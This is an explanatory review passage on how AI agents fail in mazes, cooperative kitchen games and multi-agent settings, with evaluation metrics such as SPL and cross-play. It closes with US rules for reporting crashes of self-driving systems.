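Zhang and colleagues measured how much an agent can memorise by flipping the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes. When the probability of a flip is one half, an object's appearance doesn't indicate whether it is worth collecting, so an agent can do well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still came close to the optimal reward. Even agents trained on 10,000 of the hardest mazes earned clearly more than an untrained agent, which would usually run out of time and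 end with a negative score.

At the time, researchers often tested game-playing agents on the levels used for training and added some randomness to detect memorisation. They might start the agent in a different place, or make it repeat its previous action at random moments. Zhang and colleagues found that these measures don't necessarily prevent or reveal memorisation, so testers need mazes that the agent hasn't trained on.

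Memorising the training mazes would explain why an agent does badly on most new ones. It is a weaker explanation for the failures of Ruderman and colleagues' agents, which averaged human-level performance on new mazes from a generator. These agents must have learned something that works in most mazes, but they may also have learned habits that suit the generator's usual mazes, which would be a milder form of memorisation.

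### Agents that don't use a map

An agent may also fail because it doesn't keep track of where it has been. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee et al., 2018) tested whether a learned agent gathers information about a maze and uses it later. The agent had 1,200 steps per episode. Each time it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and started again in the same maze, with the goal in the same place. An agent that remembers the layout should therefore take much less time to reach the goal again than it took the first time.

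Dhiman and colleagues used two measures. If *τ*₁ is the time of the first arrival, *τ*ₙ the time of the last, and *N* the number of arrivals, then

Latency-1:>1 = *τ*₁ / [(*τ*ₙ − *τ*₁)/(*N* − 1)]

One measure is the time an agent takes to first find the goal divided by the average time it takes to reach it again. A value of 4 means that later trips take a quarter as long, while a value near 1 means that finding the goal once hasn't helped. Distance-inefficiency is the distance travelled on the later trips divided by the approximate length of the shortest paths, so its best value is about 1.

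They then varied the starting point, the goal and the layout separately:

| Starting point | Goal | Layout | Returns faster after finding the goal? | Close to the shortest path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Same as in training | Goal already known from training | Yes |
| Random | Fixed | Same as in training | Goal already known from training | Yes |
| Fixed | Random | Same as in training | Yes | No |
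| Random | Random | Same as in training | Yes | No |
| Random | Random | Varied, 1,000 training mazes | No | No |

When trained on a single layout, the agent could use its knowledge of it. After training on 1,000 layouts, it no longer benefited from having found the goal, either on ten of those layouts or on 100 new ones. Training on 100 mazes instead of 10 raised the average reward on new mazes, but training on 500 or 1,000 brought no significant further improvement. Dhiman and colleagues suspect the agent had learned a way of exploring that works reasonably well in an average maze.

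The agent also ran on very simple layouts with only two routes to the goal. On a square loop, it took the shorter route 50.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and tended to set off in whatever direction it was facing. On a layout where the initial direction didn't reveal the choice of route, the figure was 42.6 per cent, but this result is much less informative because its standard error or spread was 35.1 points.

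These experiments make it plausible that an agent could circle through the same corridors until time runs out. They don't prove that this happened in Ruderman and colleagues' mazes, because both measures cover only what an agent does after it finds the goal. Counting how often an agent returns to the same places in an unsolved maze would be a more direct test.

*METTA* (2026) compares three methods for training agents that get several episodes in the same maze. Agents trained with two existing methods, TrMRL and ECET, tended to repeat similar routes from one episode to the next, even at the end of training. Agents trained with the new method learned to search widely in the first episode and head more directly for the goal in later ones.

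### What the averages hide

The most common measure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Many studies also report success weighted by path length, or SPL. Using the definitions in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026), where *M* is the number of episodes, *Sᵢ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *pᵢ* is the length of the agent's path, and *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest one,

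SPL = (1/*M*) Σ *Sᵢ* · *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

An agent that succeeds by a path twice as long as necessary scores 0.5 for that episode, and one that fails scores 0.

Suppose an agent has 1,200 steps in each of ten mazes, and the shortest path to the goal in each is 50 steps. In nine of them, it finds the goal after 200 steps and then uses the remaining 1,000 to return by the shortest path 20 times. In the tenth, it never finds the goal.

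| Measure | Nine solved mazes | All ten mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 per cent | 90 per cent |
| SPL on the first trip | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| SPL on the second trip | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Latency-1:>1 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance-inefficiency | 1 | 1 |

The last two measures don't change, because they have no value for an episode in which the agent never arrives. Unless the tester adds a rule for such episodes, the unsolved maze drops out of the average. The success rate does fall, but like *p*, it doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated on a few mazes. To find that out, the tester has to run the agent repeatedly on each maze and record a separate result for each maze.

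Breaking results down by type of maze helps, but it can still hide a maze that an agent never solves. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a set of 1,050 mazes for testing language models, has 50 for each combination of seven sizes and three difficulty levels. A model that always failed on one of those 50 and solved the rest would still have a 98 per cent success rate for that combination.

### Humans, mice and two AI agents

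*Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a maze from an earlier experiment in which mice searched for water in complete darkness. People explored a virtual version in which they could see only one and a half squares ahead. In an hour they collected an average of 16.4 rewards, compared with 18.6 for the mice. Individual results varied a lot, especially among people, so the difference isn't meaningful. On their first trip, both species took longer to find the reward than to get home (6.4 and 1.8 minutes for people, 8.1 and 4.5 for mice), which suggests that they remembered something about the way in.

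The two AI agents were a small reinforcement learning network (a DQN) and o1-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Given only a description of the four neighbouring squares, neither collected any rewards.

The DQN's score of zero may reflect the set-up more than its ability to learn. Many junctions in this symmetrical maze have the same four neighbours, so a network without memory has to treat them alike. Language models receive the history of their moves, so o1-mini could in principle have worked out its position.

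When Guimarães and colleagues added coordinates and orientation to the input, the DQN learned the best path after 100,000 steps, which took about a minute on one graphics processor. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than people or mice collected on average in a similar time. Those steps took about seven hours and cost $15, and the text history became too long to continue the run. A person moving at the game's speed of 1.5 squares per second could cover 600 squares in under seven minutes, so it isn't clear how the model would have done in a full hour of game time.

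### Newer language models

Unlike the 2018 agents, a language-model agent reads a description or picture of its surroundings and writes its next action, usually without having trained on that particular maze game. Many of these agents do badly on average, so testers don't need a special search to find their failures.

Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, hides the maze from the model and tells it only the size of the grid and its starting position. After each move, a short message reports what happened, such as a wall blocking the way. The agent has to find a key, use it to get a treasure and then leave through the exit. In the harder mazes, rivers carry it downstream and pits move it to another pit. Potapov compared four smaller language models with a program that moves at random:

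| Success rate (per cent) | Random moves | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Light | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, no rivers or pits, 70 steps | 24 | 11 | 65 | 79 | 28 |
| 4 × 4, no rivers or pits, 160 steps | 9 | 4 | 8 | 39 | 17 |
| 5 × 4, rivers and pits, 200 steps | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each model's result combines ten attempts at each of ten mazes. Gemini's 79 per cent could therefore mean that it solves each maze in most attempts, or that it almost always solves eight mazes and never solves the other two.

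Larger models did better on the 5 × 4 mazes. GPT-5.5 solved them about 30 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40 per cent. When Potapov had these models write notes about their position and plans before each move, the rates rose to 60 and 70 per cent. He concludes that the models don't build this information internally from the record of their moves. But these figures come from only a few runs, and writing notes also gives a model more chance to reason before it acts. Notes didn't help the four smaller models, which never solved these mazes when they wrote them.

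Agents that fail in mazes often seem not to keep track of what has happened. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that can interpret images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 17 tasks, two of which were mazes. Some models kept walking into a wall after being told about the collision, returned to areas they had already explored, or stopped before reaching the goal. When the researchers removed messages about blocked moves from four tasks, including both mazes, the average success of all four models they tested fell.

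Agents also fail partly because they have trouble reading the picture. When Wang and colleagues redrew four tasks in text characters, including the two-dimensional maze, GPT-5 did much better on most of them. In *VeriWorld* (2026), which varies the wall materials of a small 3D maze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed between 22 and 87 per cent of runs depending on the configuration, though each rate is based on only 9 or 15 runs.

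Larger mazes and extra mechanisms still cause frequent failures. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested one model from each of the Claude, Kimi and Qwen families on 50 mazes. Claude solved four, and Kimi and Qwen solved one each. No model solved any of the other 45 mazes, and none solved a maze with a gate that needed a switch. In the median episode, the agent never got closer than 47.5 actions from the goal, so most failures weren't near misses.

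In *Paint What You See* (2026), models had to draw a path through a maze with brush strokes. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on the simple maze after undoing 25 strokes, but no model solved the harder one.

*Mine Odyssey* (2026), which tests navigation in a block world similar to Minecraft, reports the strongest results. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6 per cent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9 per cent, but five of the eight models completed fewer than half. Astra's lead is 11.7 points in success rate but only 3.35 points in SPL, or success weighted by path length (53.7 against 50.35 per cent). Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average directness of the successful routes, about 0.63 for Astra and 0.68 for Opus 5.5. Astra's successful routes were somewhat less direct, perhaps because it also completed harder tasks.

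The question that Ruderman and colleagues asked becomes relevant again when success rates are this high. Astra failed 14.4 per cent of the tasks. Running it several times on each failed task would show whether it can ever complete that task, and researchers could then search altered versions of the tasks for failures that the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Learning from a failed attempt

An agent that gets another try can use what it learned from getting lost. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) explains that in most navigation tasks with a limited view, the best strategy over two episodes is to explore until it finds the target in the first, then go straight there in the second. Language models don't reliably do this by themselves, but training can help. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) rewards a model for its results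 across several episodes. In one maze example, the trained model fails twice, summarises what went wrong and reaches the goal on the third attempt by a new route. It also explored more new places than a model trained on single episodes.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) presents HExA, a method that leaves the model itself unchanged. HExA records attempts at 200 practice mazes. A language model then turns these records into a short list of useful strategies and common mistakes, with a likely cause and a correction for each mistake. The agent receives this list when it tries 243 new mazes. It has three attempts at each maze, can look back at its earlier attempts, and passes if any attempt succeeds.

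With HExA, the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 47.9 to 56.4 per cent. The rate for the larger gpt-oss-120b rose from 60.7 to 64.9 per cent, but the results with HExA varied by about 4.5 points between runs, so this gain could be due to chance. With the same model, a rival method that stores and retrieves past attempts reached 66.7 per cent. Chandra and colleagues tested ten combinations of task and model outside their own physics benchmark, and HExA was the best method in all but this one.

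Counting a maze as solved if any of three attempts succeeds also makes an agent look more reliable than it would be on a single attempt. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a rate of 60.7 per cent would mean only about 27 per cent per attempt. Even with HExA, gpt-oss-120b failed all three attempts on about 85 of the 243 mazes.

### When getting lost is dangerous

Whether a retry helps also depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose a hospital robot fails to deliver medicine on 10 per cent of its trips. If every trip has the same independent chance of failure, sending the robot up to three times leaves one delivery in 1,000 undone. If the robot instead always fails to reach the same one ward in ten, that ward still has no medicine after three attempts.

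Failing to arrive is a safety problem when someone depends on the robot and nobody else can take over in time. For a rescue robot, the relevant measure is the chance of arriving before a deadline, so a long detour can be as bad as never arriving. A late delivery robot is usually just a nuisance, unless it blocks a fire exit. Some of the policies that Amir and colleagues checked could turn on the spot forever, and a larger robot doing that in a narrow corridor would block the way for other people.

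Whether the robot can detect that it is lost also matters. A robot that stops and calls for help delays the search, but an operator can send another. Stopping early and reporting success is more dangerous, because the operator may cross an unsearched room off the list. A test for a rescue robot should therefore count false reports of success separately from failures the robot reports.

Most of the maze results have no such consequences. A language model is unlikely to have to fetch treasure from a 5 × 4 grid of rivers and pits in practice, and a low score on that task mainly indicates that the model has trouble keeping track of its position. The score becomes relevant to safety if a developer uses the same model to guide a real robot, but the developer would still have to test the robot with its own sensors and maps, in the building where it will work.

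## Cooperating agents that fail together

An agent alone in a maze fails through its own mistakes or bad luck. A team can also fail because its agents make incompatible choices, even when each can act well by itself. Gross and colleagues call this a *coordination failure*. Each agent takes the action it estimates to be best, but the team still misses its shared goal.

A shared goal doesn't prevent this, because there is often more than one good way to reach it. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor just wide enough for both. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but they block each other if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Keeping left and keeping right earn the same reward, so a pair that trains together settles on whichever rule it happens to find first. A rule like this, which works only because the partner follows it too, is called a convention.

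Suppose ten pairs train separately and five settle on each rule. Each robot always passes its own partner successfully, but only four of the nine other pairs share its rule, so it succeeds in 44 per cent of its meetings with robots from other pairs. The training record doesn't show this problem because each robot has only met a partner that keeps to the same side.

### Crowded, blocked and idle cooks

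Researchers often study such problems in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen adapted from a video game. In the usual version, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. A cook can move in four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it, but it can't send messages. A cook that tries to move onto an occupied square stays where it is, and two cooks can't swap places.

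*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) describes three recurring problems in teams trained on a long series of automatically generated kitchens. In one, a deadlock, a cook tries to put an onion in a pot, but another cook is standing on the square it needs and doesn't, or can't, step aside. Neither has learned to give way, so they stay there until one happens to move at random or the episode ends.

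If each cook had a 1 per cent chance of stepping aside at every time step, a deadlock would last about 50 steps on average. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that a single cook spends 38 steps per soup on cooking and handling objects, not counting walking, so each deadlock would last about as long as it takes to make one soup. Without randomness, a deadlock could last forever, like the turning loops that Amir and colleagues proved for some of their robots.

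In the second problem, all the cooks crowd around one pot and wait for its soup to finish, while a finished soup sits in another. In the third, one cook does all the work and the other wanders around. Tomilin and colleagues explain that training gets stuck here because once one cook earns a good reward alone, the other has little to gain from learning a useful job.

An idle cook is easy to miss because the team can still score well, but the idleness becomes a serious problem if the kitchen changes so that neither cook can reach everything. In the hardest generated kitchens, for example, the cooks often have to pass ingredients across a counter.

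Tomilin and colleagues didn't count how often these problems occurred, but they varied the number of cooks. In the table, a score of 1 is roughly what one efficient cook could deliver alone.

| Cooks | Soups delivered, small kitchens | Soups delivered, medium kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

In the small kitchens, five cooks delivered less than one cook did alone. Crowding is probably only part of the reason. The teams learned the kitchens one after another, and their score is an average over all the kitchens at the end, so forgetting earlier kitchens also lowers it. Teams of four and five forgot a great deal in the medium kitchens. In the small ones, forgetting increased much less between one cook and five, so it explains less of the decline there. Larger teams are also harder to train, because each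 cook's surroundings change as its teammates learn, and a shared reward doesn't show which cook earned it.

### Hand-written tests

If an agent's usual partners rarely get in its way, its average reward is a poor measure of how it handles a blocked path. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed unit tests from software engineering, where programmers use them to check how code handles awkward inputs. They chose Overcooked situations in which the right move is obvious to a person, then checked whether the agent made it within a time limit. Each test had several slightly different starting positions, because irrelevant details can change what a learned agent does.

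The tests fall into three groups:

- *Unfamiliar situations.* Someone has left a soup on the counter, for instance, or the agent is holding the wrong object. It should deliver the soup or put the object down.
- *Awkward partners.* The partner insists on delivering a soup while the agent is in the way, or blocks the supply of something the agent needs. The agent should step aside in the first case and take the object from a counter in the second.
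- *Partners that need watching.* The partner stands still or moves at random. The agent should notice and take over its jobs, which normally requires some memory of what the partner has been doing.

None of the deep reinforcement learning agents scored above 65 per cent. Knott and colleagues also tested agents that had not learned by trial and error. One kind imitated recorded human players. Another was a hand-designed planner that lists the jobs to be done and can account for its partner's likely next job. They tested the planner with settings fitted to human play and with settings chosen to make it as capable as possible.

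| | Unfamiliar situations | Awkward partners | Partners that need watching | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human players | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Planner at its most capable | 86% | 95% | 75% | not reported |

The planner's high scores show that the tests can be passed. The first two rows show that agents with similar average reward can differ greatly on the tests. The fitted planner earned only 8 per cent more than the imitator but passed almost four times as many of the tests with unfamiliar situations.

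The two measures also gave conflicting results on how best to train the learned agents. Starting practice games from positions in recorded human games generally raised the test scores, but average reward stayed the same for agents that trained with imitators and fell for those that trained with planners. Training with ten imitators and ten planners instead of twenty imitators raised the average reward but barely changed the test scores. The reward was measured in games with an equal mix of new imitators and planners, which favoured agents that had practised with both. The whole improvement in reward came from one of the four kitchens. The measures agreed in some comparisons. For example, agents that trained with twenty imitators did better on both measures than agents that trained with one.

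Knott and colleagues first tried testing their agents with real people. The players were so varied and unpredictable that the researchers would have needed huge samples to learn anything. Even a large study might miss rare behaviour that a big user base would eventually produce. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 games with volunteers and no failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent.

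The automated searches that worked for crashes are also hard to use here. If an algorithm controls the partner and tries to make the team fail, it can stand at the delivery counter and block it. No agent could score with such a partner, so we learn nothing about the agent from the failure. A useful search has to keep the partner's behavior close to what a real partner might do, which requires a good model of people.

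The hand-written tests also have an important gap, because Knott and colleagues discarded situations in which the right move depends on the partner's preferences, such as whether to fetch an onion or a dish when the partner is holding nothing. Discarding them made the tests fair but left out the problem of the two robots in the corridor, where either choice is right as long as both robots make the same one.

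### Pairing agents that never trained together

Cross-play tests whether agents can cooperate with partners they didn't train with. A researcher trains several teams separately with the same method, then swaps members between them and compares the new teams' scores with the original teams' scores, which are called self-play scores. If agents can't work with others that learned in the same way, they are unlikely to do better with people.

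*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses a small guessing game to show that a low cross-play score can have two causes. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a bulb. An odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He could always be right without the two sharing a convention.

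Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately. Each pair did well together, but the Bobs failed with other Alices because they had learned about only the few bulbs their own Alice used. A Bob that trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random was right with every partner. Like an agent that trains on too few mazes, the other Bobs failed because they met unfamiliar situations, which in their case were created by new partners.

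To find out which cause matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues changed where the training episodes began. They played agents from different teams together, saved every tenth position, and started further training from these positions. The agents still trained only within their own team, so they couldn't agree on a convention with anyone else, but they practised in the positions that strangers create. The table gives the average scores of ten agents.

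| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, with extra positions | Cross-play, with extra positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Counter Circuit, a larger kitchen, swapping partners cut the average score from 163 to 59. Some new pairs did as well as the original teams, while others failed completely. With the extra positions, the average rose to 140 and no pair failed completely.

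Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar positions, not clashing conventions, cause most of the trouble in Overcooked. The evidence is very good in Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play scores almost disappeared. It is weaker in Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but self-play scores also rose, leaving 71 points of the original 118-point gap. The researchers suggest that this kitchen has two equally good strategies, so some of the remaining gap could well be a clash of conventions.

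They then built a version of the game in which conventions matter more. Cooks can see only nearby squares, there are several recipes, and in some kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button to reveal the recipe, but pressing it loses points. Teams that train together avoid this penalty by inventing a code, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. A stranger doesn't know the code and may repeatedly deliver the wrong soup, which also loses points.

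In the simplest of these kitchens, ordinary teams scored 154 in self-play but −55 in cross-play, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by doing nothing. Training from extra positions raised the cross-play score only to −17. The remaining failures look much more like real misunderstandings.

Gessler and colleagues also tried two methods designed to help agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. "Other-play" shuffles the ingredients in the recipes during training so that agents can't rely on an arbitrary code. It scored 122 in self-play and 4 in cross-play. "Fictitious co-play" trains an agent with many other agents, including earlier and weaker versions of them. It scored 64 in self-play and 46 in cross-play.

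The gap between 64 and 46 is small partly because the self-play score is poor. In another kitchen, where one cook has to infer the recipe from what the other puts in the pot, fictitious co-play scored 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play. Agents that had practised in extra positions scored 170 and 112 there, a gap more than twice as large, but they were far better partners for a stranger. The cross-play score is therefore a better measure than the gap.

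Another approach changes what counts as a solution during training. Many methods look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Keeping left is one equilibrium for the corridor robots and keeping right is another, and a tiny error in the estimated rewards can change which one is chosen. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that agents dislike risk and tend towards better actions without always choosing the best one. The resulting equilibrium is unique and changes gradually when the estimates change. The paper reports performance that is substantially more robust than that of Nash-based methods in cross-play and competitive with it in self-play.

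The corridor shows what this can cost. Suppose passing is worth 1 and blocking 0, and, leaving risk aside, each robot chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(*εu*), where *u* is the expected reward of the action and *ε* is the robot's precision. If the partner keeps left with probability *q*, the robot keeps left with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*ε*(2*q* − 1)))

When *ε* is 2 or less, the only equilibrium is *p* = *q* = ½, so each robot chooses left or right with equal probability. Two robots then pass each other half the time, whether or not they trained together. That is slightly better than the 44 per cent that separately trained robots managed with strangers, but much worse than the 100 per cent they managed with their own partners. When *ε* is above 2, keeping left and keeping right become separate equilibria again. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge a general trade-off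 between expected performance and robustness. In a real corridor, giving every robot the same rule would be better.

### When agents expect different rewards

Cross-play finds failures between agents that trained separately, whereas Gross and colleagues look for failures within a team that trained together. Their method, DisQ, relies on the estimates of future reward that many agents make. For each possible action, such an agent estimates the total reward it will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can, usually counting later rewards slightly less. The highest estimate is the agent's expected return.

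In the example that Gross and colleagues give, one agent expects a return of 100 from a starting state and its teammate expects 20. The two share a reward, so they should expect about the same. Whatever return *R* the team finally gets, the two errors add up to

|100 − *R*| + |20 − *R*| ≥ 80

At least one agent is therefore wrong by 40 or more. It may be counting on help that its teammate doesn't plan to give. For larger teams, DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs. If a third agent expected 60, the total would be 80 + 40 + 40 = 160.

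The tester first runs 25 ordinary episodes and sets the threshold for a large gap at the value that only a tenth of them exceed. The tester then runs only starting states with a gap above that threshold. Rejecting a state takes very little compute, because checking it requires one calculation per agent and no simulation.

A gap between the agents' expectations suggests a conflict but doesn't prove one. Two agents that see different parts of the room may reasonably expect different things. Agents may also conflict when there is no gap, for example if both expect 100 because each plans to go through the same doorway first.

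Gross and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, with up to six agents per team. Some teams shared one network, while in others each agent had its own. They compared random testing with a genetic algorithm, which takes many random starting positions, keeps the two with the lowest rewards, and mixes and alters them to produce new ones. They then repeated both methods, using DisQ to choose which states to test. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in the lowest 5 per cent of random episodes, so about 5 per cent of random testing episodes fail in every row.

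| Team | Random testing | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, shared network | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents covering two landmarks, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents covering three landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
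| Four agents covering four landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Knight and wizard against zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

DisQ worked best with the speaker and listener, where the speaker can't move but has to tell the listener which landmark to go to. When the two agents had separate networks, the genetic algorithm and DisQ together found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes (one in every 4.4), while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 (one in every 20).

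DisQ didn't always help. With three agents and a shared network, random testing with DisQ found failures less often than random testing alone, and the genetic algorithm did much better without DisQ. With four agents, the genetic algorithm found the failures, and adding DisQ didn't raise its success rate. In the zombie game, none of the methods made a meaningful difference. The agents' starting positions explain only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward, so a method that examines only the start has almost no useful information. Depending on the type of training, 63 to 85 per cent of the failures in that game never showed a large gap at any point.

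DisQ also needs well-trained agents. For partly trained agents with a shared network, random testing with DisQ often found fewer failures than random testing alone, because the expected returns were still unreliable. By contrast, the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues learns from weak versions of an agent.

Many gaps also appear too late for DisQ. When two agents with separate networks had to cover landmarks, 22 per cent of the failures had a large gap at the start, 60 per cent developed one later, and 18 per cent never did. Gross and colleagues suggest monitoring the gap throughout the episode for teams like this. Doing so would have caught 238 of the 291 failures in 5,000 episodes. But the gap also became large in 38 per cent of the episodes that didn't fail, so the monitor would raise an alarm in about 2,000 episodes and be right in only 12 per cent of them. The alarms could help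 a tester decide which recordings to look at first, but they would be a poor reason to stop a team during a task.

All these failures were identified by low reward, which doesn't prove that poor coordination was the cause, so Gross and colleagues also looked for visible signs of poor coordination. With a shared network, the two landmark-covering agents collided in 22 per cent of failures and 16 per cent of other episodes; with separate networks, they collided in 48 per cent of failures and 22 per cent of other episodes. Collisions were more common in failures, but more than half of failures involved none.

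The speaker and listener results raise a bigger doubt about DisQ. In nearly all of the pair's failures, the listener ended up nearest to the wrong landmark, but it also did so in about 64 per cent of the other episodes. If there were three landmarks, as in the usual version of this game, a listener that picked one at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time. DisQ's best results come from teams that seem to have barely learned to communicate, so it isn't clear that the method would do as well with a team that rarely misunderstands.

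Swapping partners could help to identify the cause. If two agents fail together but each succeeds with other partners from the same starting state, the fault lies in the combination, since each can play from that state. The tester would still have to check whether the original pair had clashing plans or had reached a position that neither had practised.

### When a teammate stops working

A sound convention also fails if one of the agents following it breaks down. Knott and colleagues tested simple versions of this, in which the partner stands still or moves at random. The working agent should take over the partner's jobs, but it first has to realise that the partner has stopped. This is hard because a person who has walked away from the keyboard looks the same as one who is thinking.

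Knott and colleagues made their planner do nothing in about 60 per cent of time steps, because people can't press keys fast enough to act in every one. If these pauses were independent, a working partner would pause for five steps in a row about 8 per cent of the time, and for ten steps about 0.6 per cent. An agent that waited for ten idle steps before taking over would rarely be wrong, but it would lose half the time it takes to cook a soup. People also stop to think after finishing a job, so the agent might have to wait longer.

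The most capable planner passed 75 per cent of these tests with almost no memory, because making a new plan from the current state of the kitchen is often enough to get the work done. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an agent has noticed a breakdown. Missing a breakdown may not matter where one cook can reach everything, but it matters a great deal if somebody needs to know that the partner has stopped.

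Such breakdowns would barely change the average reward. Suppose a team normally scores 163, the self-play average in the Counter Circuit kitchen, but one partner in 200 freezes for a whole episode and the team scores zero. The average would fall by 0.8 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 14 in the agents' scores in that kitchen.

An agent that keeps learning after a failed partner is replaced can forget how to work with the original. Tomilin and colleagues trained one agent with eight partners in turn, including partners that moved at random, stood still, or handled only onions or only plates. With ordinary training, the agent quickly lost the ability to work with each partner once it moved to the next. Methods that reduce changes in the parts of the network that mattered for earlier partners preserved much more of this ability. An agent that has adapted to a temporary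 replacement should therefore be tested again with its original partner.

A broken partner in the kitchen means fewer soups, but when vehicles coordinate closely, one breakdown can involve many of them. At an intersection without traffic lights, for example, a computer could reserve a time for each car to cross, so that cars pass through the gaps between one another at 15 metres per second. If a car breaks down in the middle, on a spot that another car is due to cross every half second, the next two can't stop in time, even if all the other cars brake immediately. This is because a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.07 seconds at full speed. If the warning takes one second to reach the other cars, the next four can't stop in time.

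With two seconds between cars, none would hit the broken car if the warning were immediate, and only one would if it came a second late. The short gaps that make the intersection efficient also make a single fault more dangerous. At those gaps, two more cars would arrive every second if they relied entirely on their reservations and received no warning. A test of such a system should therefore include broken cars and delayed warnings, and count the vehicles involved in each failure.

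## Crash records of driving systems on public roads

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in simulators, where the tester chooses the situations the agent faces. A robotaxi on a public road faces whatever traffic is there, so its crash record amounts to random testing under real conditions of use. Calculating a crash rate requires both the number of crashes and the miles driven. The US regulator collects crash reports but doesn't require companies to report mileage.

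### What companies must report

The current rules of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, are in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to the manufacturers and operators it names. The order treats driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems separately. A driving system (Levels 3 to 5 on the car industry's scale) performs the whole task of driving in at least some circumstances. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must stay engaged throughout.

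For both kinds, a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, inflates an airbag, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle has to be towed away. The technology must have been on during the crash or at some point in the 30 seconds before it, so a crash still counts if the technology hands control back to a human just before impact.

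Companies report less serious crashes of driving systems once a month. They must include a crash if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if the car was the only vehicle involved, or if the car itself hit something. Driver assistance systems have no monthly report. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA first issued the order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The 2023 amendment introduced a five-day deadline for reporting less serious crashes and a new definition of when a system counts as "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment added the $1,000 threshold and ended most duplicate reports of the same crash. A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could therefore be due entirely to the new rules.

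The threshold may also affect injury counts. As worded, the order doesn't seem to cover a minor injury if nobody goes to hospital, the damage is small and another vehicle hit the self-driving car.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing its crash-reporting order, estimates that companies will report about 5,400 crashes involving driving systems and 3,700 involving driver-assistance systems each year. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It rejected requests to collect mileage, near misses or independently verified reports because it uses the order to detect defects early rather than to compare companies.

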